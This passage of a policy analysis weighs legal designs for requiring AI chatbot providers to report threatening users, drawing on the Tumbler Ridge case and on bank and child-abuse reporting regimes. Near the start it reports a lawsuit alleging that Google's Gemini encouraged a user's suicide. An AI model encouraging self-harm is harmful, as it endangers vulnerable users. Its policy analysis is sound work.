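Lior's other example is a lawsuit that a father filed against Google in March 2026 after his son, Jonathan Gavalas, took his own life. The complaint alleges that the Gemini chatbot encouraged him to do so, and that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks without anyone restricting it. If this is true, the case differs from Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff read the conversations and made a decision. A duty to report that applies only after a human has reviewed the case would reward companies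 that don't review flagged accounts.

Lior acknowledges that an overly broad duty might lead providers to stop monitoring, since they can't be expected to act on threats they don't know about. She expects courts to reject such deliberate ignorance now that the danger is well known. She also concedes that even trained therapists predict violence badly, that content moderators are unlikely to do better, and that there would be many false alarms across millions of users. She therefore proposes starting with a narrow duty, limited to conversations that a provider's own systems have already flagged.

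The lack of a named victim is a more serious legal obstacle. Tatiana Tarasoff's killer had made clear whom he meant to attack. OpenAI has not suggested that the Tumbler Ridge attacker identified the school or her family as targets in June 2025, and users who fantasise about violence often name nobody. Some American courts have since required only that harm be foreseeable, while others have required a closer link to a particular victim. Under the stricter approach, families like those in Tumbler Ridge would probably lose in court.

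Those families and the province of British Columbia are now testing the idea in lawsuits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs' case is stronger because executives overruled employees who had recommended calling the police. The province's claim that one call could have prevented the attack is weaker, since a court would have to decide what the RCMP would have done with the information. Altman's written apology may help the plaintiffs less than it seems to, because British Columbia's 2006 Apology Act prevents courts in the province from treating an apology as evidence of fault.

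Canadian law gives the plaintiffs less support than American law would. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to reveal that a man charged with aggravated sexual assault had described a plan to kidnap, rape and kill prostitutes, although legal privilege would normally have kept this secret. The court required a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group. The ruling permits disclosure in such cases but did not settle whether anyone must disclose. Its conditions also resemble the standard OpenAI used when it decided not to call the police.

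Litigation is a slow and unpredictable way to make policy. Companies often settle, which compensates the families but creates no rule for other providers. If a case does reach judgment, the rule will be based on one set of facts and will give other providers little guidance on unclear cases. Damages also have no fixed limit, so a company unsure what it must report might report almost everything. The advantage of litigation is that a court can examine a single decision in detail, including the conversations themselves, which a regulator reading yearly totals cannot do.

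### Reports to a triage body

A third design would put an independent body between providers and the police. In the version that Diab attributes to "some commentators", AI companies would report concerning activity to a digital safety commission, where trained threat assessors would decide what to pass on to the police. Canadian banks already report to a financial intelligence unit that works in a similar way. The proposal has not been drafted in detail, so it is undecided what would trigger a report and what the penalty would be for failing to make one.

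The name is confusing, because the Digital Safety Commission in C-34 would not do this triage work. Its three to five members would write rules, check compliance and impose fines, and under its guidelines, urgent cases would go directly to the RCMP. Giving it that work as well would be risky, because companies would be reporting doubtful cases to the office that could fine them and would have a strong incentive to report too many.

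Diab grants that a triage body would reduce over-reporting to the police and make someone accountable for the decisions. His objection that companies would still have to scan everyone's conversations is weaker for large providers, which already do so to enforce their own rules. Under a triage body, trained assessors would review the results, and they could be given information that no provider has, such as whether a second company had banned the same person or whether the police knew of guns in the home. In Tumbler Ridge, an assessor with that access could have considered OpenAI's alert together with the hospital admissions and the seized guns.

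The body would have this advantage only if it had access to police and perhaps medical records, which would make it much more powerful than an office that just receives and forwards alerts. Without that access, its staff would read the same fragments as OpenAI's reviewers, only later. Even with access, delay would be a problem. A threat to carry out an attack that evening requires a police response within minutes, so any workable version would let providers call the police directly about emergencies and send only uncertain cases to the assessors.

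### Reports straight to the police

Soon after the shooting, David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. Federal ministers used the threat of regulation to get faster action from OpenAI. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, warned that the government would step in if the company did not change. In early March, Evan Solomon obtained assurances from Sam Altman. One, which O'Leary's letter had not included, was that OpenAI would review past cases under its new protocols to see whether it should report any of them.

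A direct duty has the advantage of simplicity, since every provider would know whom to contact and no intermediary would delay the report. Drafters would have to define what triggers the duty, which supporters have tended to leave open, and set the fine for failing to report. A fine large enough to influence a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would also give it a reason to report every ambiguous case.

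Diab's main argument against the duty is that AI companies would know too little to carry it out. He rejects the comparison supporters often make with doctors, banks and internet providers, who already have to report. A doctor who suspects child abuse has examined a child, and an internet provider that finds abuse images has found the crime itself, but a chatbot company would have to predict what a person will do from the text of a chat. Professionals who assess threats find this hard even when they can use a person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons to judge intent, capability and inclination. Diab argues that a duty would turn technology companies into private predictors of violent crime.

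The best reply to Diab is that providers' lack of context is a reason to require reporting. The police can find out about guns, earlier calls to the home and criminal records, while the provider cannot. A provider that doesn't report an alarming conversation is therefore deciding without that context that the person is harmless, which is the kind of prediction Diab considers it unfit to make. OpenAI's leaders made that decision in June 2025. A duty to report reasonable suspicion would require less judgement from the company than its current policy does, since its staff would no longer have to decide whether an attack was imminent.

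Banks are more comparable to AI providers than Diab allows. A bank clerk who reports a strange transfer has usually seen no crime and knows little about the customer beyond the account. The law requires the clerk only to report the suspicion and leaves the investigation to others.

This reply does not resolve his worry about volume. OpenAI made about two referrals a day worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, which police forces can handle, but nobody knows how many it would make under threat of a fine. Legislators could limit the duty to cases in which a trained reviewer has read the conversation and recorded a reasonable suspicion. That would keep unreviewed software alerts away from the police, but it would also tempt a company to hire fewer reviewers or to discourage them from recording suspicions. Requiring companies to review serious alerts within a fixed time would partly solve this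 problem.

Diab prefers agreements like the one with OpenAI, negotiated with each large provider and informed by police and mental-health experts. Such agreements can be reached quickly. The government got OpenAI's promises within about a month of the shooting, whereas C-34 may not produce even a recommendation on a duty until the 2030s. But an agreement binds only the companies that sign it, and nobody can fine a company for breaking a promise to a minister. Careful companies are also the most likely to sign. The police have most reason to worry about providers with no reviewers and no interest in the subject, and those providers could decline.

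The Tarasoff case shows that reporting a threat to the police may not be enough to protect the victim. The therapists warned the campus police about their patient, but the police released him after finding him rational and accepting his promise to stay away from Tatiana Tarasoff. The court extended the duty to the victim because the report to the police had failed. Most AI providers could not warn a victim because they would not know the person's name. The effect of a direct duty to report would therefore depend on how the police responded. A law that requires providers to report would need to give the police the staff and training to follow up.

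Several American measures come close to such a duty without imposing one. California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions, which Geist treats as the emerging international norm for chatbots, require providers to refer users who may harm themselves to crisis services. C-34 extends this approach to users who threaten others. Florida's proposed AI Bill of Rights, in the version its Senate considered in 2026, would require companion chatbots to alert parents when a child expresses an intention to harm themselves or others. Parents may know far more about the child than the police do, but they may also be the people in danger, as the attacker's mother was in Tumbler Ridge.

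A bill introduced in Congress on 25 June 2026 would require developers of the most advanced models to report the models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). These reports would cover the models themselves, not suspected terrorist use. Senator Scott's bill on terrorist groups' use of AI would impose no duties on providers. A 2015 Senate bill would have required internet companies to report terrorist activity they knew about, but it never became law.

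### Which designs would reach organised violence

Most of these proposals respond to Tumbler Ridge, and their reporting triggers suit cases where a person talks about killing. C-34's guidelines would concern the risk that "an individual" will kill or seriously injure someone. Neither a recruiter asking a chatbot to translate a video nor a supporter drafting an appeal for money would meet that test. The bill defines terrorist content broadly enough to include recruitment, training and fundraising, but for chatbots the definition applies only to output. Operators must reduce the risk of producing such content but need not report users who ask for it. The bill also excludes private messages, which matters more for groups than for individuals. The FBI alleges that the Tumbler Ridge attacker and James Bryant planned the murders in private Discord messages, which the bill would not cover.

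The C-34 clause on notifying the police may reach further than its drafters intended. It has no exception for armed conflict, so it would cover a rebel fighter abroad who described a coming ambush on soldiers. The Commission could exclude such cases in its guidelines.

Lawsuits are poorly suited to cases involving groups. A negligence claim requires that the provider knew a user was dangerous and, in many courts, that it could have identified the victim. When a group divides its work among several accounts, no single account may look dangerous. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a related claim by the family of a man whom an Islamic State gunman had killed in an Istanbul nightclub. The family argued that social media companies had aided the attack by letting the group use their services, but the court found that failing to remove the group's supporters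 was not enough to make the companies liable. The claim arose under an anti-terrorism statute, so the ruling does not prevent a negligence case, but it suggests that American judges will go only so far in holding a company responsible for what an organisation does.

A triage body could be most useful against groups, because it could connect reports that mean little separately. Three providers might each notice an account that produces propaganda for the same movement, but only a body that receives all three reports could see that the accounts share a phone number. For this to work, the reporting duty would have to cover support for a group as well as threats to life, and the body would have to keep reports on people who had threatened nobody.

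The reach of a duty to report directly to the police depends on what triggers it. A duty limited to threats to life would mostly produce reports on lone individuals, and would occasionally expose a plot when a member described it openly. A duty to report suspected terrorism, as in the 2015 bill, would cover recruiters, fundraisers and translators, along with the journalists and researchers who handle the same material. It would also require each provider to decide which organisations count as terrorist.

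## How banks report suspicious transactions

American banks have worked for decades under the kind of duty that some politicians now want for AI providers. The US system is based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and since 1996 banks have used a standard form, the suspicious activity report (SAR). A bank that suspects a customer of a crime must tell the government and not the customer. Banks and other financial firms now file millions of SARs a year, so there is good evidence on what the duty costs, but much less on how much it helps the police.

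### From an alert to a database

Suppose a café owner who usually deposits $2,000 in cash a week starts depositing $9,500 every few days. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not they look odd, and people who want to avoid that report often keep their deposits just below that amount. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that federal bank examiners use, describes software that would flag these deposits. Simpler software applies fixed rules, such as an alert for repeated cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000. More advanced software compares customers' activity with their own history or with that of similar businesses. A cashier can also raise an alert. A subpoena for a customer's records should prompt the bank to look at the account, though it isn't enough by itself to require a suspicious activity report.

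An analyst then examines the deposits alongside everything else the bank knows about the café. If the owner has been selling off equipment for cash, the analyst may close the alert. If nobody can explain the deposits, the bank has to decide whether to file a report.

The regulation, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, covers transactions of $5,000 or more. A bank must report one if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime or that the customer is evading the reporting rules. It must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for the customer, if it knows of no reasonable explanation. "Reason to suspect" covers a bank that overlooked obvious signs, much as the Tarasoff rule covers a therapist who should have seen the danger. The provision on unexplained transactions goes further than the proposals for AI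 providers, because the bank need not suspect a particular crime.

A bank sends its report of a suspicious transaction to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that serves as the US financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national body that receives such reports. The bank must file within 30 days of first detecting the facts behind the report, or within 60 if it has not yet identified a suspect. If the matter needs immediate attention, it must also telephone the police.

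FinCEN mostly stores the reports for other agencies to search. According to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 464 federal, state and local agencies can use its search tool. Users ran more than 63.9 million searches in the year to September 2025, about 61.4 million of them by federal agencies that have built the data into their own systems. FinCEN wrote about 540 analytical reports for investigators and other users. The report on the café owner might therefore go unread until a detective in another state searches for his name.

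The customer would probably never find out about the report. Bank staff may not reveal that a suspicious activity report exists, even in response to a subpoena, and government officials may do so only as part of their official duties. The customer could not easily sue the bank either, because a legal safe harbour protects companies from being sued over their reports. Congress created it in 1992, as FinCEN explained in an advisory to banks, and it also covers voluntary reports below $5,000. The statute doesn't mention good faith, and American courts have disagreed about whether it protects malicious reports.

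A bank that wilfully fails to report a suspicious transaction can face a civil fine as large as the transaction, up to $286,184, and regulators can treat each missing report as a separate violation, according to the law firm MoloLamken in *What are the potential civil penalties for violating the Bank Secrecy Act?* In October 2024 FinCEN fined TD Bank about $1.3 billion, nearly all the penalties it imposed that fiscal year. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million in a case involving hundreds of late SARs, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. FinCEN does not fine banks for reporting an innocent customer, so a bank in doubt has good reason to file.

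### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canadian police cannot search the suspicious transaction reports that banks file. Banks send them to the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre of Canada (FINTRAC), an agency separate from the police. FINTRAC analyses the reports and must pass information to the police if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the information would help an investigation into money laundering or terrorist financing. The police therefore hear of a customer only if both the bank and FINTRAC are suspicious. In the early 2020s FINTRAC received more than half a million suspicious transaction reports a year and sent out roughly 2,000 disclosures, each of which could draw on many reports. Police can also tell FINTRAC whom they are investigating and ask for help.

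The British system lies between the American and Canadian ones. The FIU is part of the National Crime Agency, the national police body for serious crime. FIU staff pick out urgent reports, including those on terrorism, and send them to the relevant police force. They make most of the others available for officers to search. A bank employee who fails to report a suspicion can go to prison for up to five years.

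A British bank that suspects a payment is criminal can also report it to the National Crime Agency and ask for permission to make it, which gives the bank a legal defence. The agency has seven working days to refuse. Its *Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs) Annual Report 2017* (2017) records 419,451 SARs received in the year to September 2016. Only 289 were requests for a defence against a terrorist-financing charge, and the agency refused 19 of them. Total filings have roughly doubled since then. A similar channel could be useful to AI providers, because police may prefer that a suspect's account stay open while they investigate. OpenAI had no police advice on this when it closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account.

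### Volume and cost

American financial firms, including banks, casinos and money-transfer firms, filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022. That is about 13,000 a day, compared with OpenAI's two referrals a day worldwide. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), also using FinCEN data, gives 4.1 million for the calendar year, of which banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.19 million. The two periods overlap by nine months, so the difference in dates is unlikely to explain the whole gap. One count may leave out corrected or follow-up reports.

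The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 of its members for *Getting to Effectiveness*, which gives the most detailed figures on the work behind the reports. In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs, or roughly one for every 25 alerts. They employed over 14,000 people to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act and related rules, at a cost of about $2.4 billion.

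Small banks spend less on compliance than large banks, but it takes up a larger share of their expenses. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 11 banks. Their direct compliance costs in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million. The three smallest each spent about 2 percent of their operating expenses on compliance, and the three largest less than 1 percent. GAO did not choose the banks to be representative, but the pattern is plausible because even a small bank needs trained staff and software. Under a similar duty, a small AI company would probably also spend a larger share of its budget on compliance than a large one.

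Estimates of the time a single SAR takes differ tenfold. FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours, while a Bank Policy Institute survey found 21.41, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. The difference depends largely on how much of the preceding investigation each estimate includes, and banks have an interest in a high number. For the 2.19 million reports that banks and credit unions filed in 2025, FinCEN's estimate implies about 2,000 full-time jobs and the banks' estimate more than 20,000.

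### Whether investigators use the reports

The best-known European figure comes from a 2017 study by Europol, the EU's police agency. *From Suspicion to Action* used 2006 to 2014 statistics from national financial intelligence units and concluded that investigators followed up only about 10 percent of reports, a share that had not changed since 2006. Europol, which the EU funds, used the study to argue for closer cross-border cooperation. Countries count reports differently, and the United Kingdom and the Netherlands accounted for about two-thirds of the total, so the average is a poor guide to any one country's system.

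The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for banks, got a lower figure in a survey it ran for its campaign to reform the rules. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of SARs led to an inquiry from law enforcement. The institute later wrote in a press release that only about 4 percent of the 640,000 SARs "resulted in any follow-up". The survey can't support that claim, because it covered only some of the banks, and an investigator can read a SAR in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

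Surveys of investigators are more favourable. For its 2020 review, GAO surveyed 5,257 staff at six federal agencies, including the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. More than 72 percent had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, and they most often found them useful for identifying new subjects or expanding existing cases. GAO has no stake in the result, and its sample was large and representative. But the survey counted anyone who had used the reports even once in those four years, and it covered cash reports as well as SARs.

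FinCEN reports that about 91 percent of the database users who answered its 2025 survey found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime. About 1,400 people answered, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the results' usefulness. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that response rates to FinCEN's 2018 to 2022 surveys ranged from 2 to 10 percent. Investigators who rarely use the database had little reason to reply.

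In fiscal 2025, 88.6 percent of the criminal investigations opened by the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, had at least one Bank Secrecy Act report about the main subject, but only 11.7 percent started from such a report. About nine in ten of those started from a SAR, so SARs started roughly a tenth of the investigations. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the system, attributes the whole 11.7 percent to SARs and argues that the reports are losing value every year. But a report can be useful without starting a case, for example by revealing a second account or a business partner. In fiscal 2025, the FBI arrested 5,957 people in cases tied to the reports, though FinCEN does not explain what the reports contributed.

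Better evidence is lacking mainly because the agencies have not collected it. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that agencies mostly did not record whether a report had helped, so FinCEN could not tell banks which kinds were worth filing. A 2021 law requires the Justice Department to publish statistics on whether reports help, but none of the agencies the department first asked could supply them. The department later planned to track results through its drug task force programme, but it closed the programme in 2025.

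The reports clearly help investigators who already have a name to search for. The evidence that they expose crimes nobody was looking for is much weaker, and nobody knows what share of the 4.8 million reports is useful. None of these studies measures deterrence. Some criminals presumably avoid banks because of the rules, but they don't appear in the statistics.

### Terrorist financing

Money launderers hide the proceeds of crime, often in large amounts. People who finance terrorism may start with wages, loans or donations, and what makes this a crime is how they intend to use the money. In a 2015 Norwegian Defence Research Establishment study of 40 jihadist plots in Europe, about three-quarters had cost less than $10,000 each. Some plots therefore involve no payment large enough that an American bank must report it.

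Even large sums can look ordinary. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $400,000 to $500,000, and the hijackers kept accounts at American banks in their own names. Staff of the 9/11 Commission found that no bank had filed a SAR about the hijackers before the attacks, and that even in hindsight nothing in their transactions should have prompted one. The $28,500 that Syed Rizwan Farook borrowed through an online lender in late 2015 would also have looked like an ordinary loan, since he had a job. Weeks later, he and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California.

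Small transfers have sometimes helped investigators. In July 2015 the FBI questioned Mohamed Elshinawy, who lived in Maryland, about $1,000 he had received from Egypt. Islamic State had sent him at least $8,700 in all to pay for an attack, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The public record doesn't show whether a SAR led agents to the transfer. Because SARs are confidential, it is hard to learn when they have succeeded or failed.

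The FBI's figures suggest that the reports matter less for terrorism than for financial crime. In fiscal 2025, 15.1 percent of its active international terrorism investigations had a link to a SAR or a cash report, compared with 38.8 percent of its complex financial crime investigations. In its international terrorism cases, 279 subjects appeared in SARs. Another 581 appeared under a separate programme for transnational organised crime groups that the US government has designated as terrorist organisations. These groups include several drug cartels designated in 2025, so part of what now counts as reporting on terrorism concerns drug trafficking.

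Banks can also stop terrorist money without having to suspect anyone. The Treasury publishes a list of people and organisations under sanctions, and a bank that finds their property must freeze it and report the freeze. Staff only need to establish whether the customer is the person on the list. This is simpler than judging behaviour, but it misses anyone the government hasn't already identified. Among the Bank Policy Institute's members, the median rate of true matches was one in 2.5 million, and some banks found none. The members spent about $173 million on sanctions compliance.

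US police can also send banks the names of people they reasonably suspect, on credible evidence, of money laundering or terrorism, and ask whether these people hold accounts. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN passed on 1,065 such requests, 58 of them about terrorism, to nearly 14,000 institutions and received 64,259 positive responses. These requests suit terrorist financing better than reports based on a bank's own suspicion, because the police start with evidence that the bank lacks. Banks that register may also share information with one another. More than 65,000 SARs mentioned such sharing that year, but only about 80 of these concerned terrorism.

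### What happens to customers

Filing a suspicious activity report doesn't require a bank to close the account. But a bank that keeps a customer it has reported several times may have to justify that decision to its examiners, and closing the account is often easier.

Cannabis businesses are an extreme case. Their trade is legal in many US states but remains a federal crime, so under 2014 FinCEN guidance, banks must file SARs on them even if they obey state law. According to *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025), in the trade publication The Marijuana Herald, about 80 percent of these SARs record only that a customer is in the cannabis business, and about 13 percent record that the bank has ended the relationship. These percentages are shares of reports, so they do not show how many businesses lost accounts. The 80 percent figure matters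 more for lawmakers because when a reporting trigger covers a whole category of people, most reports may contain no suspicion at all.

Charities that work in conflict zones have similar trouble, because they send money to places where armed groups operate. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, an American group that campaigns for charities and wanted the rules changed, published a survey in which about two-thirds of US nonprofits working abroad described banking problems. Delayed transfers affected 37 percent and closed accounts 6 percent. These figures suggest that banks delay charities' transfers much more often than they close their accounts, though a delay can still be serious for a clinic that needs fuel. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the account of Dahabshiil, a company that many Somalis in Britain used to send money to their families, but a court temporarily stopped it. Some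 governments have also used financial rules against their political opponents.

Secrecy makes it hard for customers to challenge a mistaken account closure. On 2 September 2026, US regulators reminded banks that they may tell a customer that a closure relates to suspected fraud, and may ask where money came from, as long as they don't reveal a suspicious activity report. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) notes that the statement changed no legal requirement. But banks that have long preferred not to explain closures now have less excuse for staying silent.

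### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

US regulators now accept that the system rewards paperwork. In October 2025 they told banks in guidance that they need not document each decision not to file a SAR. In April 2026 FinCEN and three bank regulators proposed broader changes. JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) describes Treasury officials' complaint that current rules too often measure success by the volume of policies and reports. According to FinCEN's summary of the proposal (2026), once a bank had set up a proper programme, its regulator could bring certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it, and would have to consult FinCEN first.

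The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, but none of the proposed rules were final by late October. FinCEN has suggested giving firms 12 months to comply after a final rule, so the changes are unlikely to affect the number of SARs before late 2027. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) concludes that the proposal would not change the essential structure of banks' programmes. In November 2026, FinCEN dropped a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on smaller cross-border transfers, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

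Raising the dollar thresholds would cut the number of reports more directly than the proposals to change how regulators judge banks. FinCEN calculated for GAO's 2020 review that doubling the thresholds would have reduced SARs by 21 percent and cash reports by 65 percent in 2018. Law enforcement agencies objected that they would lose information, but they seem to use little of the cash data. From 2014 to 2023 they accessed about 5.4 percent of cash reports through FinCEN's portal, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024), which summarises a later GAO review. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from 1972 and would have been $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation. Officials find it hard to reduce reporting once police have access to the reports, even if few people read them.

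### Applying the model to AI providers

Some of the banking rules could apply to AI providers with little change. A safe harbour would protect a company that reports a user in good faith, and legislators could write that condition into the law to avoid the American uncertainty about whether good faith is required. Banks also have a person review what the software flags before they file a report, and OpenAI already does the same.

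Thirty days is a reasonable deadline for reporting a pattern of deposits but far too long for reporting someone who may be about to attack. The requirement to telephone the police at once is a better model. The US rule for loan and finance companies in the eCFR lists suspected terrorist financing as a reason for such a call.

Lawmakers would also struggle to find an equivalent of the $5,000 threshold for AI conversations. Officials can estimate how many bank reports a higher threshold would remove, but conversations have no dollar amount on which to base one. The bank rule for unexplained, out-of-character activity would work even worse, because people often ask chatbots strange questions out of curiosity or for a story. A rule for AI conversations would have to describe the danger in words, and reviewers would interpret those words differently.

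The law requires banks to verify their customers' identities, which on average accounted for 29 percent of compliance costs at the 11 banks GAO studied. Investigators can therefore search suspicious activity reports by name, and most of the reports' value seems to come from these searches. If an AI provider has no verified name to give, the police would have to identify the user before checking their own records. Requiring providers to verify everyone's identity would solve this, but it would affect every user in order to make a small number of reports more useful.

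The secrecy required of banks would be harder to apply to AI providers. It prevents a launderer from moving the money, and it might similarly stop a member of an armed group from warning the others. But a strict ban on alerting the user could conflict with OpenAI's appeals process and with the crisis referrals in Canada's Bill C-34. When a distressed person makes threats, responding openly may do more good than staying silent, so a law might require secrecy only when the police ask for it.

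A report about a conversation would also reveal far more than a SAR, which contains transactions and a bank's explanation of why they looked suspicious. A chat may include the user's illnesses, sexuality or family quarrels. Putting this in a database that hundreds of agencies can search would be a much greater intrusion, especially if most of the people in it had done nothing wrong. Canada's approach is a better fit, because FINTRAC keeps the reports and the police see only what it decides to disclose.

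Legislators could also design a new system to track the results of reports, which the American system has failed to do. Each report could have a number, and the police could record under that number whether they already knew the person, whether they visited, and whether they found a plan or a weapon. This would be cheap to set up for a few thousand reports a year, but the US agencies have found it very hard to add tracking to a system that receives 4.8 million.

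## How online platforms report child sexual abuse material

Internet companies in the United States must report the child sexual abuse material they come across, and AI providers already file such reports in large numbers. This duty is narrower than that of banks, which must report customers whose behaviour looks suspicious. Congress first imposed the duty on internet companies in the late 1990s, and the current rule is section 2258A of Title 18, the federal criminal code. Reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit with government funding, has run since 1998.

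### What section 2258A requires

A company must report once it has "actual knowledge", which the statute does not define, of facts that point to an apparent offence. The clearest case is a moderator who opens a file after a user complains and sees a child being abused. The company does not have to identify the child or prove their age, because the offence only has to be apparent. But actual knowledge is a higher bar than the bank rule's "reason to suspect", so a platform that never looks at its users' files has nothing it must report.

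In Section 2258A, Congress chose not to require companies to monitor their users or search for illegal material, partly because courts might treat a company that searched on government orders as a government agent. The large platforms scan anyway, and most reports would not exist without that scanning.

In December 2020, EU privacy rules stopped platforms from voluntarily scanning private messages, until legislators passed a temporary exemption the following year. During the gap, reports about EU countries fell by about 58 percent, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, although the American duty to report had not changed. The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026. The EU reinstated it in July, to run until April 2028, but excluded certain end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

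A company that knows of an apparent offence must report it "as soon as reasonably possible". The report must include the company's contact details and the facts. Nearly everything else that would help the police is optional, including the user's email address, the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and the file itself. The company must keep the reported material for a year so that investigators have time to ask for it.

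A platform can be fined only for knowingly and wilfully failing to report. PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Title 18, §2258A*, puts the maximum fine for a first offence at $850,000 for services with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for smaller ones. For repeat offences, the maximums are $1 million and $850,000. These fines are tiny compared with the $1.3 billion that TD Bank paid, and a company can avoid them by filing a report containing almost no information for the police.

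The statute also allows, but does not require, a company to report facts suggesting that someone is planning such an offence. Even for planned crimes against children, Congress let companies choose whether to report, as OpenAI could in June 2025.

The REPORT Act of May 2024 raised the fines, which had started at $150,000, and lengthened the storage period, which had been 90 days. It also extended the duty to report to child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which an adult communicates with someone he believes to be a child in order to commit a sexual offence. Enticement often consists entirely of messages, so companies now have to report some conversations as well as files. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, enticement reports rose 158 percent in 2025, to 1.4 million, and trafficking reports rose 323 percent. NCMEC attributes much of the increase to the Act, so it is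 poor evidence that the crimes became more common.

### From the platform to the police

Suppose a man in Denmark uploads an abuse video to an American storage service, and the service reports him to NCMEC. NCMEC's software first checks whether its analysts have already seen the video. If they have not, an analyst may watch it and label it with the child's estimated age and details such as whether it shows violence, which help the police decide what to look at first. NCMEC then uses the IP address to work out where the man was, and makes the report available to the Danish police.

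The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) normally sends reports about people in the United States to one of 61 regional task forces of state and local police that specialise in internet crimes against children. Federal agencies take the American reports that NCMEC cannot tie to a state. NCMEC works with police in 170 countries and territories, and Interpol passes reports on to some countries with which NCMEC has no direct connection. In 2025 NCMEC marked more than 53,000 reports as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

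NCMEC is the largest working example of a triage body, but it sorts reports without holding many back. It makes even its weakest reports available to US federal agencies, marked "informational". This gives police access to nearly all reports, but leaves them most of the work of deciding which ones matter. Canada's FINTRAC, by contrast, discloses only information that meets a legal test.

### Matching known files and judging new ones

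Platforms find most abuse material by hash matching, the fingerprint comparison that OpenAI also uses. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes little when someone crops or resizes the image, so it also finds close variants. Companies can share a list of hashes without sharing the images, because nobody can rebuild an image from its hash.

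NCMEC analysts review a file at least three times before they add its hash to the list. By the end of 2025 the list held 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies used it voluntarily. Hash matching works well because offenders trade the same files for years. According to NCMEC, images of one child have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over two decades, and only 48 percent of the images that companies submitted in 2025 were unique.

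The most widely used hash-matching tool is Microsoft's PhotoDNA. A European Commission evaluation from November 2025 cites an estimate that it wrongly matches no more than one image in 50 billion. That figure covers only the chance that the software confuses two different pictures. Some matches still turn out to be wrong, perhaps because a file should never have been on a list. In 2024, Google's human reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items (0.54 percent) that its hash matching flagged in the EU.

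A new image has no hash on any list, so a platform needs a classifier trained on earlier examples of abuse to find it. Classifiers for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them, work on text. Yubo, a French social app popular with teenagers, uses both kinds of classifier. Its moderators took no action in 13 percent of the cases that the software flagged as grooming in 2024, down from 20 percent the year before. The error rates of Google and Yubo come from different kinds of service and cover different offences, but one would expect a gap this wide between recognising a copy and interpreting something new.

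The best-known mistaken report involved a new picture. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom the New York Times named only as Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment with a doctor. His phone copied them to Google's servers. Google's software flagged the material, a human reviewer agreed, and the company closed his account and reported him to the CyberTipline. The San Francisco police obtained warrants for his searches, location history, messages and photographs. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but had trouble reaching Mark to tell him, because he had lost his email address and phone number along with the account.

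Google's reviewer made an understandable error, because the photograph could not show that the nurse had asked for it. The police investigated Google's report and found this out, so in that sense the division of labour worked. But the inquiry exposed most of Mark's digital life to a detective, and Google refused to restore his account even after the police had cleared him. Section 2258A gives no one in his position a remedy. A law for AI providers could require them to reconsider a ban when the police close a case without finding a crime.

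### What 21.3 million reports contain

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, more than four times the number of suspicious activity reports that American financial firms filed. Members of the public sent about 170,000 and companies sent the rest. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but only about 300 did so that year, and five of them accounted for over three-quarters of the total. A decision by one of the five can therefore change the total by millions. Reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC began letting platforms combine duplicate reports about a single viral file.

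About 77 percent of the 2025 reports concerned users outside the United States and 9 percent users inside it. NCMEC could not determine the location of users in the remaining 14 percent. Most reports made under American law are for police in other countries because the largest platforms are American.

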